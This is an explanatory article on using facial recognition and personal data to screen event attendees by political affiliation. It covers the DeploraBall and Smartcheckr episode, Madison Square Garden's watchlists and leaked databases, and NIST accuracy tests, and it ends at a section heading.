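# Facial recognition and personal profiling to screen event attendees by political affiliation

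## What political screening at the door means

Political screening is the practice of admitting or refusing people at an event because of their known or presumed political views or affiliation. An organiser can do it with only a guest list and a web browser. Facial recognition, combined with the records that public bodies and companies hold about individuals, could extend it to people who haven't told the venue their names or opinions. Before staff can turn away a guest with a valid ticket over politics, the system's operator has to capture the guest's face, match it to a name, attach a political label to that name, and decide whether the label bars entry.

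*Momentum builds to ban Madison Square Garden's 'surveillance empire'* (Lane, 2026) reports that the New York arena has used facial recognition to bar lawyers with cases against it. *Madison Square Garden Made Dossier on Activists Who Opposed Facial Recognition* (Cox, 2026) reports that the arena also kept a file on three critics of its face scanning, but not that anyone used the file at the door. The organisers of the DeploraBall, a party in Washington for supporters of Donald Trump in January 2017, watched for suspected infiltrators. No venue is on record as scanning ordinary ticket-holders and turning them away because of their party.

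### From a face to a decision

The camera at the entrance supplies only a picture. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face, then crops and shrinks it, often to a square of 112 or 256 pixels a side, which is too coarse to show hair or skin pores. The feature extractor, now a neural network trained on photographs of many people, turns the square into a list of numbers called a face template. The comparator scores the similarity of two templates, commonly from 0 to 1. No two photographs of a person are identical, because light, expression, head position and camera noise vary, so the operator has to choose a score above which the system reports a match.

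A template does not itself include a name. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, distinguishes verification, which compares a new image with one specific known face, from identification, or one-to-many search, which searches a whole database. Unlocking a phone is an example of verification. The guest at the arena has not claimed an identity, so the operator needs identification.

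A watchlist is a set of stored faces, usually with names and instructions to staff, so a watchlist search can identify only people someone has already added. To identify a ticket-holder who isn't on the list, the operator needs a much larger collection, such as photographs of customers who have enrolled their faces, or an open-web face search such as PimEyes, which matches a photograph against faces from public websites and returns the pages where they appeared. The name on the ticket is a poor substitute, since it may be only the buyer's, and buyers bring friends or pass tickets on.

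Once the operator has a name, they can look up people-metadata, which means facts attached to a person's name, phone or account, such as address, purchases, contacts, locations and posts. Some of it is in public records, such as the voter file, a state's list of registered voters. Data brokers sell much of the rest. *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)*, a page from California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy, gives the legal definition of a data broker as a business that knowingly collects and sells personal information about consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. The operator must still establish that a record belongs to the guest and not a namesake, which specialists call record linkage, and then work out what the record implies. Party registration is a recorded fact, but a magazine subscription or a circle of online friends supports only a guess about the guest's politics.

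Vendors have offered to link faces to personal data for some years. In May 2019 the trade publication Biometric Update reported that a start-up, SentiaGPR, had launched a ticketing platform that used facial recognition to match concertgoers to their social media accounts. Its chief executive, Richard Ryan, described a "geo-fence", a virtual boundary around an arena, within which the company would monitor posts to more than 40 platforms. The company said it was targeting buyers with stolen credit cards, ticket resellers and possibly terrorists. The article did not mention party politics. Because the description came from the company, it is better evidence of what a vendor thought it could sell than of what the product could do.

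The decision on entry comes last, and staff usually take part in it. The National Academies' *Use Cases*, a chapter of the 2024 report, describes how an arena screens for people who threaten a performer. When the system finds a likely match, security staff question the guest and ask for identification, and they may refuse entry if the document confirms that the guest is on the list. This check can reveal that the system has mistaken the guest for someone else, but not that it has misjudged the guest's politics.

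The steps do not always run in this order. An owner who starts with a list of known opponents has labelled them before the doors open, so the camera system only has to find their faces. A system that guessed people's politics from their faces would not need their names. This would be a form of what European law calls biometric categorisation. Facial analysis of this kind, which estimates traits such as age or sex, is a different technique from facial recognition, although the Congressional Research Service notes that sellers sometimes market one as the other.

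### Practices that resemble it

Much of the face scanning at arenas and stadiums has nothing to do with politics. Political screening is most often confused with face ticketing, which Major League Baseball offers at some ballparks as Go-Ahead Entry. An adult fan enrols by taking a selfie in the league's app, and the league keeps a numerical token linked to the fan's account. At the ballpark, a camera recognises fans as they walk through and validates their tickets. Fans who prefer not to take part use a standard gate, and staff scan the ticket if the camera fails to match an enrolled face.

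Facial ticketing is spreading. Biometric Update reported in March 2026 that the Calgary Flames, an ice hockey team, had installed a system from the vendor Wicket, and that Wicket had expanded its agreement with Major League Soccer. The attraction is mostly speed. *Facial Recognition Technology Use in Stadiums* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, mentions shorter queues at entrances and concession stands and easier collection of mobile orders. Enrolment links a face to a named account, which provides the identification that political screening requires. But fans have agreed to enrol, a match lets them in, and nobody has labelled them by political affiliation.

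Threat screening is closer in form to political screening because it also checks a crowd against a watchlist, possibly without the crowd's knowledge. According to the National Academies, Taylor Swift's security team has put the number of her known stalkers at about 3,000, many of whom attend her shows. Ruff (2025) recounts in *Privacy vs. Security* that the team scanned concertgoers without telling them, using a kiosk that played videos of her rehearsals. Threat screening differs from political screening in its grounds for refusing entry, since stalkers are listed for what they have done, regardless of their politics.

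That distinction is only as reliable as the watchlist. Ruff points out that no set guideline determines who goes on a watchlist, and someone compiling a list of threats can come to treat membership of a disliked group as a threat in itself.

Madison Square Garden's ban on opposing lawyers is the standard example of exclusion over a private dispute with the owner. The National Academies classify it as screening by professional affiliation, and the lawyers' party loyalties play no part in it. Critics of an owner are harder to classify. Someone who complains about a team's management has a grievance about sport, but most people would consider campaigning for a law against face scanning political. An owner who barred the campaigner would be acting on both a personal grudge and a political opinion.

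Organisers can also vet attendees by hand. For a campaign dinner, an organiser may read the names of people who have asked to come, look up what they have posted, and strike some off the list. The motive can be just as political as when cameras are used, and this is also political screening under the definition above. But the applicants have supplied their own names, a person reads the evidence, and the refusal usually arrives before anyone has travelled to the venue. Each extra name also adds work, so vetting by hand is practical for a dinner but hardly so for a full arena.

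An invited dinner may also have a different legal standing. In the US, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars public accommodations, which are businesses open to the public, from refusing people because of race, colour, religion or national origin. These rules, found in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, cover places such as theatres, concert halls, sports arenas and stadiums, but exempt private clubs and other establishments "not in fact open to the public".

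Federal law does not list politics among the prohibited grounds for discrimination, so that exemption matters little here and local rules matter more. In Washington, the D.C. Code's *Definitions* largely exempt a "distinctly private" club or institution from the rules on public accommodations. A club cannot claim that status if it has 350 or more members, serves meals regularly, and regularly takes payments from or on behalf of nonmembers to further trade or business. An organiser who sells tickets to anyone and vets the buyers afterwards would probably find it harder to call the event private than one who sends out invitations.

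### Whom the screening is meant to catch

Discussions of screening "by politics" tend to conflate named opponents, members of a movement, and everyone who supports a party. Screening for each group requires different data and produces different errors, and the law treats each differently.

Named opponents are individuals whom an owner or organiser has picked out, such as a persistent heckler or an official of a rival campaign. Whoever picks them has already decided their political label, so the remaining risks are a false alert, which wrongly reports that a guest is on the watchlist, and a miss, which fails to flag someone who is. Both risks depend heavily on the quality of the photographs. If the list is short, most of the crowd is scanned but otherwise left alone.

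Membership of a movement is harder to establish, because few movements keep a list that outsiders can consult. The operator has to infer it from posts, photographs of rallies or known associates. A reporter who covered a march, or a resident who stopped to watch it, may appear in the same photographs as the organisers, so the operator can identify someone correctly but wrongly refuse them entry as a member of the movement.

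A party has too many supporters for any ordinary watchlist. To refuse them, the operator has to identify and label every guest, including those it means to admit, and it can make a mistake when matching the face, linking it to a record, or interpreting the record. Political affiliation can also mean party registration, membership or support, which don't always match. A guest may have registered with one party twenty years ago and voted for another ever since. The organiser has to decide which of these counts before anyone can judge whether the system labelled a guest correctly.

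The choice of target also affects which laws apply. The National Academies note that political affiliation is not a protected class under federal law, so a guest refused for party membership has no federal claim on that ground. Some cities and counties ban such discrimination, but they define the protected group differently. The D.C. Code defines political affiliation as belonging to or endorsing a political party, so a Washington venue that refused everyone registered with one party would violate the ban. Refusing a guest for broader political views might not violate it. *Bans on Political Discrimination in Places of Public Accommodation and Housing*, a survey of such laws on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, cites a D.C. ruling that the statute did not cover a club's ejection of a member over general political beliefs.

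Miami Beach protects involvement in groups that support or oppose candidates or lobby officials, which covers many movements as well as parties. Seattle goes further and protects any idea or belief about the purpose, conduct or basis of government, along with conduct reasonably related to that idea or belief.

Even a broad law may let a business refuse a particular person. Businesses can still exclude people for past violence, including violence elsewhere, because they are then acting on conduct, not ideology. The Volokh Conspiracy also describes a 2020 decision by Seattle's civil rights office about a restaurant that had denied service to a member of Patriot Prayer, a political group with some apparent violence in its past. The office concluded that the restaurant could do so because its staff believed that the man and other patrons might fight. The decision sets no precedent, and it concerned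 one man whose membership was already known.

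## Cases on record: the DeploraBall and Madison Square Garden

The clearest report of an organiser using a search tool to keep out political opponents is about the DeploraBall, a party for Trump supporters in January 2017. The makers of a new tool called Smartcheckr reportedly used it to look for left-wing opponents among the ticket buyers. Smartcheckr later became Clearview AI, a New York company whose app compares a photograph of a stranger with billions of images copied from public websites. There is far more evidence about Madison Square Garden, from a leak, court papers and reporting by several newsrooms, but that case has less to do with politics.

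### Ticket buyers at the DeploraBall

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, revealed Clearview's existence in January 2020 and published a book about the company, *Your Face Belongs to Us*, in 2023. In a talk at the University of Virginia's law school, she traced the idea to the 2016 Republican National Convention. Hoan Ton-That, the Australian programmer who built the tool, attended with his friend Charles Johnson, a former writer for the right-wing site Breitbart. Surrounded by strangers, they talked about how useful it would be to know whom to befriend and who was a "liberal infiltrator".

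Hill said that the DeploraBall was one of the first places where they used the technology. They worried that liberals would disrupt the party, so they tried to see who had bought tickets and refuse the liberals. They judged the effort a success after turning away at least two people from an anti-fascist coalition in Washington.

She learned of this from a PowerPoint presentation in which the founders offered Hungary their technology for border control. Her evidence for the result is therefore a sales document, and the founders had reason to make a small trial sound impressive. Her account gives a minimum number of people refused but not the number checked, so readers can't calculate how often the tool missed an opponent or misjudged a supporter. It also leaves open who decided that the two belonged to the coalition, and on what evidence.

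Hill describes a check on people who had bought tickets and doesn't mention a camera at the door. Buyers normally supply a name, so the search may have started from names, photographs or both. On this evidence, the DeploraBall's hosts used an early face-search tool to help vet a guest list, not to scan a crowd. It is also unclear whom they meant to exclude. Hill writes of keeping out "liberals", which would mean refusing people for their general political views. But both refusals she reports involved people in an activist movement, whom the hosts might have kept out for fear of disruption, whatever they thought of liberals in general.

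In *The Far-Right Helped Create The World's Most Powerful Facial Recognition Technology*, a HuffPost investigation, O'Brien (2020) followed the same circle through private messages, videos and interviews. The article does not mention the DeploraBall, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Hill, but it gives some idea of what the tool could have done by then. Ton-That took on two engineers in 2016, one to help collect faces from websites and social media and the other to write a recognition algorithm. Smartcheckr registered as a New York company in early 2017, within weeks of the party. Around the same time, Johnson was telling acquaintances about the facial recognition tool he was helping to build. The tool could plausibly have been a working prototype in January 2017, but it is much less likely to have been a finished product.

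Ton-That later played down what the company could do. In 2017 a Smartcheckr consultant, Douglass Mackey, offered the company's services to Paul Nehlen, a Republican running for Congress in Wisconsin. For $2,500 a month, Smartcheckr would target voters and donors and research Nehlen's opponents in "unconventional databases". The proposal also promised that Ton-That's search and facial recognition technology could analyse voters' social media and views on various issues. When reporters asked, Ton-That said Mackey had worked for the company for three weeks, the proposal was unauthorised, and the technology it described "did not even exist".

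O'Brien doubts this, since Johnson had been boasting about the technology for most of a year and another worker's résumé mentioned testing the company's "flagship product". Both sides could be partly right, because a program could find other photographs of a face without being able to tell what the person thinks about taxes or immigration. But the denial still casts doubt on the Hungarian presentation, since either the founders exaggerated the tool's abilities to Hungary or Ton-That later understated them to the press.

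In his reply to O'Brien, Ton-That apologised for his past writings and said he had once explored a range of ideas, "not out of belief in any of them". He said that Johnson was not an executive, employee, consultant or board member of Clearview, but would not say whether Johnson owned part of it. Johnson first asked to be left out of the article, then wrote that Ton-That was doing good work for the country.

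### Two proposals for the border

In March 2017, two months after the party, Ton-That emailed his business partners under the subject line "Border patrol pitch". According to Mother Jones' *Clear and Present Danger* (2025), he hoped the US government would connect the company's software to surveillance cameras at the border. As in conventional police work, the software would compare arriving migrants' faces with mugshots to find people with an arrest record. Ton-That also proposed political screening. He wanted to check arrivals for "sentiment about the USA" by searching their social media for posts such as "I hate Trump", and to pick out anyone with an "affinity for far-left groups". He gave just one example of such a group, a major Hispanic civil rights organisation that has since changed its name from the National Council of La Raza to UnidosUS.

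Political screening at an event would need the same chain of steps. The labelling rule in the email was crude even for its own purpose. It would have treated a person's view of a president as their view of the country, but someone who dislikes a president may be devoted to the country.

Ton-That told Mother Jones that its assertions contained "inaccuracies and errors", but would not say which ones. Clearview declined to comment. By then Ton-That had stepped down as chief executive and resigned as president, though he kept a seat on the board.

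In the Hungarian proposal, by contrast, the founders labelled people in advance. According to Hill, they told Hungary that they had already loaded the system with the identities of people associated with the financier George Soros and his Open Society Foundations, which fund human rights and pro-democracy groups. Hungary's leader, Viktor Orbán, was hostile to both. The cameras would only have had to match faces, and nobody at the border would have had to search a traveller's posts. In the terms used for events, this was a watchlist of a movement, built from its members' ties to a donor.

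Both documents are evidence of what the founders wanted to sell, but neither shows a government sorting travellers by opinion. Clearview later won the US immigration agency, ICE, as a customer. EPIC's *The Shocking Far-Right Agenda Behind the Facial Recognition Tech Used by ICE* (2025), a notice from the privacy group that supplied Mother Jones with agency records, says that ICE has used the app mainly in the division that investigates crimes such as trafficking and drug smuggling, although that division has also taken part in deportation raids. Hill told her audience that she found the history "kind of a reassuring tale". The founders were first inclined to sort people by politics, but the company ended up helping police to solve crimes, a course that a legal settlement reinforced.

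### Madison Square Garden and the lawyers

Madison Square Garden Entertainment (MSG), led by executive chairman and chief executive James Dolan, runs the New York arena, Radio City Music Hall and the Beacon Theatre. The company began using facial recognition in 2018, according to The A.V. Club's *Madison Square Garden has been surveilling anti-surveillance activists*. In The Markup's 2023 interview *Face Scanning and the Freedom to "Be Stupid In Public"*, Hill said that MSG first installed the system to identify security threats and only later used it on lawyers.

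Accounts of the case often do not clearly distinguish between a file, a watchlist entry and a ban. A file is a document about a person and has no effect at the gates by itself. A watchlist entry triggers an alert when the person arrives. A ban is a decision to refuse entry, which the company can make with or without cameras.

MSG put the lawyers on a watchlist and banned them. Its "attorney exclusion list" covered lawyers and firms that were suing it. The company took the lawyers' portraits from their firms' websites, collecting about 1,200 photographs from more than 90 firms, according to press reports. In December 2022 Hill and a colleague reported in the New York Times that guards at Radio City had pulled aside a lawyer who was trying to chaperone her nine-year-old daughter's Girl Scout troop at the Christmas show. Guards had also turned lawyers away from basketball and hockey games and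 from a Mariah Carey concert.

The bans applied to everyone at a listed firm, whether or not they worked on the case. The woman in the Radio City incident was on the watchlist because of where she worked. An A.V. Club article that appears to describe the incident says her firm was involved in a suit against a restaurant that MSG owned.

Hill went to a New York Rangers hockey game with a personal injury lawyer to see the system in use. Thousands of people were entering, but a guard had come over by the time the two women picked up their bags from the conveyor belt. He asked the lawyer for identification, then told her she was not welcome until her firm dropped its suit. This is first-hand evidence that the watchlist worked as fast as an ordinary bag check, at least for one person whose firm had published a good portrait of her.

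Fortune's *Madison Square Garden owner James Dolan stands by his decision* (2023) reported in January 2023 that Dolan was standing by the use of facial recognition to ban the lawyers. The guard told Hill's companion that she could come back when the suit ended, which fits an owner who saw the exclusion as a response to litigation. The Free Speech Project's *Madison Square Garden's use of facial recognition technology to bar certain lawyers* (2023) reports that the policy led to several lawsuits, an inquiry by the state attorney general, bills in the New York legislature, and a state judge's opinion that the policy broke civil rights law.

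According to The Markup's interview, MSG had been turning lawyers away for months before any newspaper covered it. When Hill asked some of them why they had told nobody, they said they had assumed this was just a thing that happens. If lawyers, who know how to complain, did not think their exclusion worth reporting, then a shortage of reports about political exclusions at other venues is weak evidence that none have taken place.

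### Fans and critics

MSG has also excluded people with no lawsuit against it. The A.V. Club summarises a report by The Verge about a man who had designed a shirt with the slogan "Ban Dolan" several years earlier. When he went to a show at one of the company's venues for the first time in decades, the scanners reportedly flagged him, and staff told him he was permanently banned from all its venues. If the account is right, MSG put him on its watchlist and banned him for mocking its owner.

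A second case involves a transgender woman and Knicks fan whom WIRED magazine called Nina Richards to protect her privacy. West Side Spirit's *Madison Square Garden Database Allegedly Listed LGBTQ Status of VIPs* (2026) recounts WIRED's April report that MSG staff had added her face to the recognition system, followed her at games over two years, and tracked her every movement on one night. Sources told WIRED that she posed no threat. Much of the story comes from a lawsuit by Donald Ingrasselino, a security vice president at MSG. He alleges that the company's chief security officer worried about how an openly transgender fan would affect its reputation and made up a stalking allegation to justify banning her.

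These are one party's claims in a legal dispute, and they do not concern politics, but they bear on the distinction between screening for threats and screening for other reasons. If Ingrasselino is right, a manager wanted someone out for reasons unrelated to safety, and the company's procedures required only that he describe her as a stalker. An operator who disliked a guest's politics could likewise label the guest a threat, and the records would show a security ban.

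Press reports also describe a council inside the company that scores each face on the watchlist, and an instruction to staff to watch protests. The scores rank people the company has already listed, so they offer little evidence of how anyone got on the list. The instruction is closer to politics because it directs attention to demonstrators. Yet any arena has ordinary reasons to watch a crowd outside its doors, and the instruction is not evidence that MSG later refused entry to any of the protesters.

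The file on campaigners against facial recognition became public in June 2026, after hackers stole and published company data. Cox reported that it was a document called "Facial Recognition Activists.docx" and that other people inside MSG could open it. The A.V. Club identifies its three subjects as Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future; Albert Fox Cahn, founder of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project; and Adam Schwartz, privacy litigation director at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. For each, MSG had gathered background information, social media handles, follower counts, and quotations and screenshots of their posts about face scanning. Fight for the Future's *Madison Square Garden was keeping tabs on facial recognition activists* adds that the pages on Greer, a trans woman, misgendered her and linked to her opinion articles and to news stories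 that quoted her.

This evidence shows a file on Greer, but no watchlist entry or ban. Some retellings go further. *Facial Recognition at Madison Square Garden* (2026), a post on the widely read security blog Schneier on Security, says the arena flags activists who oppose the technology and describes Greer as "one of the people that MSG alerts on". An alert would require a watchlist entry, and neither Cox nor Greer's organisation reports one.

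Greer responded that large companies "can and will use surveillance tech to punish critics". That is a prediction, although the shirt designer's experience gives it some support. The file may also have a more innocent explanation. Companies routinely keep notes on their public critics, and a press office preparing for a debate about face scanning might compile much the same document. MSG's treatment of its other critics makes that explanation harder to accept without question, but the file alone is not enough to establish why it was compiled.

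### Risk scores, and the suit against WIRED

The same leak contained a database of famous guests. 404 Media's *Hackers Publish Knicks and Madison Square Garden Data Online* first reported that the database rated some celebrities "Low Risk" or "High Risk". On 9 July 2026 WIRED published a longer analysis, *Madison Square Garden Kept a List of Gay Celebrities*. The "talent" database had 39,539 entries for well-known people in business, technology, politics, media and sport, and for their guests. About 400 entries included a risk score.

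A source with knowledge of the matter explained the scale to WIRED. The lowest mark, "flag", meant that staff should discuss the guest with a supervisor, and above it were low, medium and high risk. According to the source, a score meant that the person had done something in publicity or on social media that caught the attention of "the wrong people". Criticizing the team, or even complaining about rude treatment at a gate, could be enough. The source said MSG kept physical threats in a separate database.

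Some entries support this account. Staff had marked the comedian Adam Pally as not to be hosted "due to previous comments", and Pally has at times criticised the team's management. The rapper Fat Joe had publicly praised Dolan but was listed as a medium risk, which the source attributed to his connection with another rapper, Jadakiss, who had criticised Dolan. Other entries fit the account less well. Anna Wintour, the global editorial director of Vogue, was listed as a medium risk although WIRED found no record of her disparaging Dolan.

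Most of these people were denied only free tickets. The arena uses "host" to mean giving someone free tickets, so those marked "DO NOT HOST" could still buy a seat. The A.V. Club's *Taylor Swift's wedding venue reportedly keeps a list of guests' sexuality* likewise describes the scores as a way to decide who gets free tickets. WIRED found one entry, for the rapper Lil Tjay, that read "BANNED FROM MSG", and he had recently been in an altercation at one of the company's theatres. The talent database is therefore a set of files with notes about hospitality, and it contains little evidence of bans.

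WIRED's documents included several complaints from people who believed that MSG had put them on its facial recognition blacklist by mistake, but they did not appear to include guests' face data. The magazine also reported on the company's monitoring of critics. MSG's security staff once asked local police to visit a teenager in Colorado over a single tweet, and an employee joked about it in a text message that WIRED reviewed.

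WIRED's headline came from another field, in which 93 entries were labelled "LGBTQIA". The magazine wrote that MSG's reason for using the label was "unclear". The company sued a week later. Madison Square Garden Entertainment's *Verified Complaint* (2026), filed in a New York state court on 16 July, accuses WIRED's publisher, two reporters and the magazine's editorial director of defamation by implication, which means arranging statements so that they convey something false even if some of them are true. MSG says they falsely implied that it used sexual orientation to track, rank or exclude people. It also accuses them of inducing an employee to break confidentiality. It seeks damages, a correction or retraction, and a jury trial.

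MSG says the label served hospitality. The company says it added an "orientation" field to its customer software in August 2022, the year it began marching in New York's Pride parade, and used the field to invite people to Pride events, find sponsors and direct charitable gifts. Five employees could edit the field and nine more could view it, not counting technical staff. Only two members of the physical security team could open the customer software, and neither could see that field. According to MSG, the "list" in the headline existed only because the reporters had filtered a spreadsheet.

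In MSG's own data, 4 of the 93 people with the LGBTQIA label (roughly 4 per cent) had an entry under "Threat Management notes", the field that contained the comments about risk. Of about 1,100 people the company had labelled heterosexual, 96 (roughly 9 per cent) had one. This is good evidence against any suggestion that the LGBTQIA label led to a risk note. The first group is small, so the gap could easily be chance, and MSG chose the comparison for its own lawsuit. But a policy of marking gay guests as risks would be expected to produce the opposite pattern.

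MSG does less to rebut the claim that it flagged its critics. It says that risk notes typically reflect earlier incidents at its venues, doubts about identity, or the conduct of a person's fans or associates. The last of these is consistent with what WIRED's source said about Fat Joe, but the note about Pally's "previous comments" fits WIRED's explanation much better than the company's. The Desk's *Madison Square Garden sues Wired over clickbait article* (2026), which is critical of the magazine, notes that MSG does not dispute assigning risk assessments to some celebrities.

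MSG says it has permanently banned only about 120 people, out of millions of visitors, in roughly the past five years, and that each of them can seek reinstatement. That figure probably leaves out bans that end when a lawsuit does, given what the guard told Hill's companion. Otherwise it would be hard to reconcile with a watchlist of 1,200 lawyers. MSG also says its security records concern specific misconduct, generally at a venue, such as theft, fights and unauthorised entry. Neither the lawyers nor the shirt designer fit that description. In the complaint, which is about the LGBTQIA labels, MSG does not explain the file on the three activists.

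WIRED stood by its article and made it free to read. It called the suit "baseless and ridiculous" in a statement that the Coachella Valley Independent, a California newspaper, reprinted in July. The newspaper's editor pointed out that WIRED had never said MSG tracked gay guests in order to discriminate against them. Much of the case depends on that point, because MSG objects less to individual facts than to what readers would infer from seeing a label for sexuality beside a label for risk. The complaint gives only the company's side, and under defamation law MSG must show that the defendants knew the implication was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

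### Politics in the arena's records

Some of the leaked fields recorded political facts. WIRED found 32 candidates whom the talent database listed as "supported by MSG PAC", the company's political action committee. It also found hundreds of current and former elected officials. MSG's complaint confirms that the database has fields for elected office and for campaign and legislative contacts. Neither WIRED nor the company describes a field for a guest's party registration or opinions. The larger customer database, with over 10 million entries, appears from WIRED's description to consist mostly of contact details. It includes Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City and a former sponsor of a bill against biometric collection at such venues, but it also includes one of the reporters who wrote the story, so an entry doesn't show how MSG regards a person.

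The political entries that WIRED describes mostly identify the company's supporters. Nearly 60 people were in the database because they had signed a letter or testified in favour of the arena's operating permit, which Dolan was trying to renew in 2023. They included union leaders, a lobbyist and the owner of a pizza restaurant in the station below. WIRED suggests that the company may have used free tickets to advance its political interests, and notes that none of these supporters had a risk score. The lack of scores means less than it seems to, because only about 1 per cent of all entries had a score, and the expected number among 60 people chosen at random would be less than one.

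The database shows that MSG rewarded political allies with free tickets, but not that it refused opponents at the door, though a company that records its allies can easily work out who is missing. By MSG's own account, thirteen employees in its government affairs group could read the Threat Management notes, so the people who dealt with politicians could see which guests their colleagues had marked as a concern. It is not known whether they used this information.

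A third leaked database contained a request for "a full threat management check" on Jessica Tisch, an official who became New York's police commissioner three months later. It also contained her home address and personal telephone number. MSG's complaint may explain the request. It describes an unnamed prominent person whose identity check during a ticket purchase returned a doubtful result, so staff carried out further checks before completing the sale. If that person was Tisch, the request was about fraud. Either way, MSG had a file on her, but there is no sign that it banned her.

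The closest MSG came to refusing someone for political reasons was its treatment of Tony Simone, a member of the New York State Assembly. In January 2023 he called the company's facial recognition "dystopian". West Side Spirit reports that MSG then withdrew his invitation to drop the puck at the Rangers' Pride Night. The sequence suggests retaliation against an elected official for a position on public policy, and Simone has since introduced a bill to restrict the practice. But he lost a ceremonial role, and the report does not say that MSG put his face on a watchlist or would have stopped him from buying a ticket. His party also played no apparent part, and MSG might have treated a politician from the other party the same way for the same remark.

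The same is true of the three activists. MSG took notice of them because they hold the political position that venues should not scan faces, but that position also concerned MSG. In every instance so far in which the company acted against a critic, the critic had criticised the company or its owner, and nothing in the leaked fields suggests that it is interested in guests' views on anything else. The refusals at the DeploraBall were more plainly political, because the organisers had no private quarrel with the people they refused and objected to them as members of an opposing movement.

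Hill sees the arena as an example of "surveillance creep", in which an owner installs a system for safety and then finds other uses for it. She argues that facial recognition allows a new kind of discrimination, based on traits that the law does not protect, such as a person's employer or political beliefs. MSG has already discriminated by employer, using the names and clear portraits that law firms publish in their staff directories. Legislatures, campaigns and advocacy groups often publish similar pages, so an owner could build a watchlist of politicians or professional activists the same way. This method would not work for ordinary supporters, because parties do not publish portraits of their voters.

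## Putting a name to a face at the entrance

Madison Square Garden could rely on portraits from staff directories because its system only had to compare each arriving face with a fairly short list. To name everyone else in the crowd, an operator needs a much larger collection of faces or another source of names. In most systems, false alerts become more common as the collection grows.

### How a watchlist search works

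Before the doors open, staff load photographs of the listed people, and the software computes a face template from each one. At the entrance, it detects each guest's face in the camera image, computes a template and compares it with every stored one. If the highest similarity score reaches a set threshold, the system alerts a guard. Otherwise the guest walks on, probably unaware of the search.

Different algorithms' scores have no common scale. Patrick Grother, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart in his talk *Face Recognition* (2026). An algorithm from 2024 scored the pair at about 6,804 and one from 2025 scored it at 0.41, and both scores counted as strong matches. An algorithm from 2014 scored the pair at 0.56 and failed to match them. A score is meaningful only relative to how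 often two strangers would reach it. As the 2014 result illustrates, a venue that never updates its software won't get the accuracy that vendors now advertise.

The system's owner chooses the threshold. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the listed people whose stored photograph is old or who turn away from the camera, but more strangers also score high enough to trigger an alert. A higher threshold triggers fewer false alerts but misses more people on the list. No threshold eliminates both errors, because photographs of two different people, especially identical twins, sometimes score higher than two photographs of the same person.

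Police often search without a threshold. Their software returns a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps eight, and an investigator reviews them. This would not work at an arena gate, because every guest would need human review. As Grother points out, such a search always returns candidates, even when the person is not in the database.

### Why longer lists cause more false alerts

Let f be the false match rate, the chance that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. If a watchlist holds n faces and the comparisons are independent, an unlisted guest has a (1 − f)^n chance of getting through all of them without a false match. The chance of at least one false match is therefore 1 − (1 − f)^n, which is close to n × f when that product is small.

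Grother applies this to a casino with a list of 500 known cheats and a false match rate of one in a million. Each honest visitor has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of setting off an alert, so 10,000 visitors a day would produce about five false alerts. At the same rate, a list of 1,200 lawyers would produce about 24 false alerts in a crowd of 20,000. With a million stored faces, about 63 per cent of unlisted guests would match somebody. The operator of a very large list therefore has to raise the threshold and accept more misses.

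NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a technical note from 2022, explains that most one-to-many algorithms compare a face separately with each of the n entries on a list, but a significant minority do not. Some of that minority adjust the scores so that the false alert rate stays roughly constant as the list grows. The operator can learn the rate for such an algorithm only by running one-to-many trials.

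### Accuracy in the NIST tests

NIST runs the main public test of these systems, using photographs that the developers have not seen. It measures how often an algorithm misses a person who is in the database and how often the algorithm returns a match for someone who is not. Because a developer could improve either figure by moving the threshold, NIST fixes one and compares the other. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N* reported in February 2024 that the comparison allowed three false positives per thousand searches. To stay within that limit when searching 12 million faces, an algorithm that compares the photograph with each face separately would need a false match rate of about one in four billion.

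The best algorithms miss very few people under these conditions. In July 2024, ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) put the miss rate of an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC at 0.15 per cent, with one false positive per thousand searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced in August 2026 that its latest algorithm had come first in NIST's mugshot tests, including one against 12 million people, and had made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry at matching border photographs to visa photographs. The announcement gives no absolute error rates.

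These results come from the strongest entries, tested on fairly good photographs. NIST described the main collection in its 2019 evaluation as 26.6 million "reasonably well-controlled live portrait photos" of 12.3 million people. It also used smaller sets of profile views, webcam pictures and "wild" images. People posing for a mugshot or visa photo stand still and face the lens in decent light, while an arena guest may be looking down at a phone, half hidden behind another fan.

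### Faces in a moving crowd

Good algorithms handle more of this than they used to. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, then searched it using less flattering pictures from other years. In the 2026 version of the exercise, algorithms ranked the 2004 portrait first, with a high score, for photographs with heavy shadow, a steeply tilted head and even a full profile. For a few harder pictures, they found only a weak match or did not rank the portrait in the top 50. The exercise used only one man's face, so it can't give an error rate, but it shows that algorithms can now sometimes match a face photographed from an awkward angle.

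Grother still advises keeping photographs within a "capture envelope", the conditions in which an algorithm works reliably. His tightest version lets the head turn or nod by only about five degrees. Outside the envelope, the algorithm misses more people and can also make more false matches. When he shrank face images to 32 by 24 pixels, comparisons between different people produced high scores. A distant camera could therefore increase both kinds of error. The camera also takes many frames of each guest, and a system that searches all of them gives a stranger several chances to match someone on the list. Keeping only the sharpest frame would reduce that risk.

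Accuracy also depends on the stored photograph. In a NIST test with 1.6 million people, a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI failed to find 15.5 per cent of women and 22.3 per cent of men whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, when they were in their early teens. Accuracy was best for people between 30 and 60. A recent staff portrait of a lawyer in her forties is close to ideal, and much more useful than an old school photograph of a student activist.

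Field results from private entrances are scarce. Grother cites the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system generated "thousands of false-positive matches" according to the US Federal Trade Commission. In December 2023 the commission barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Without the number of customers scanned, the count does not give an error rate, but it shows that a business can run a watchlist badly on a large scale.

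### Differences between groups

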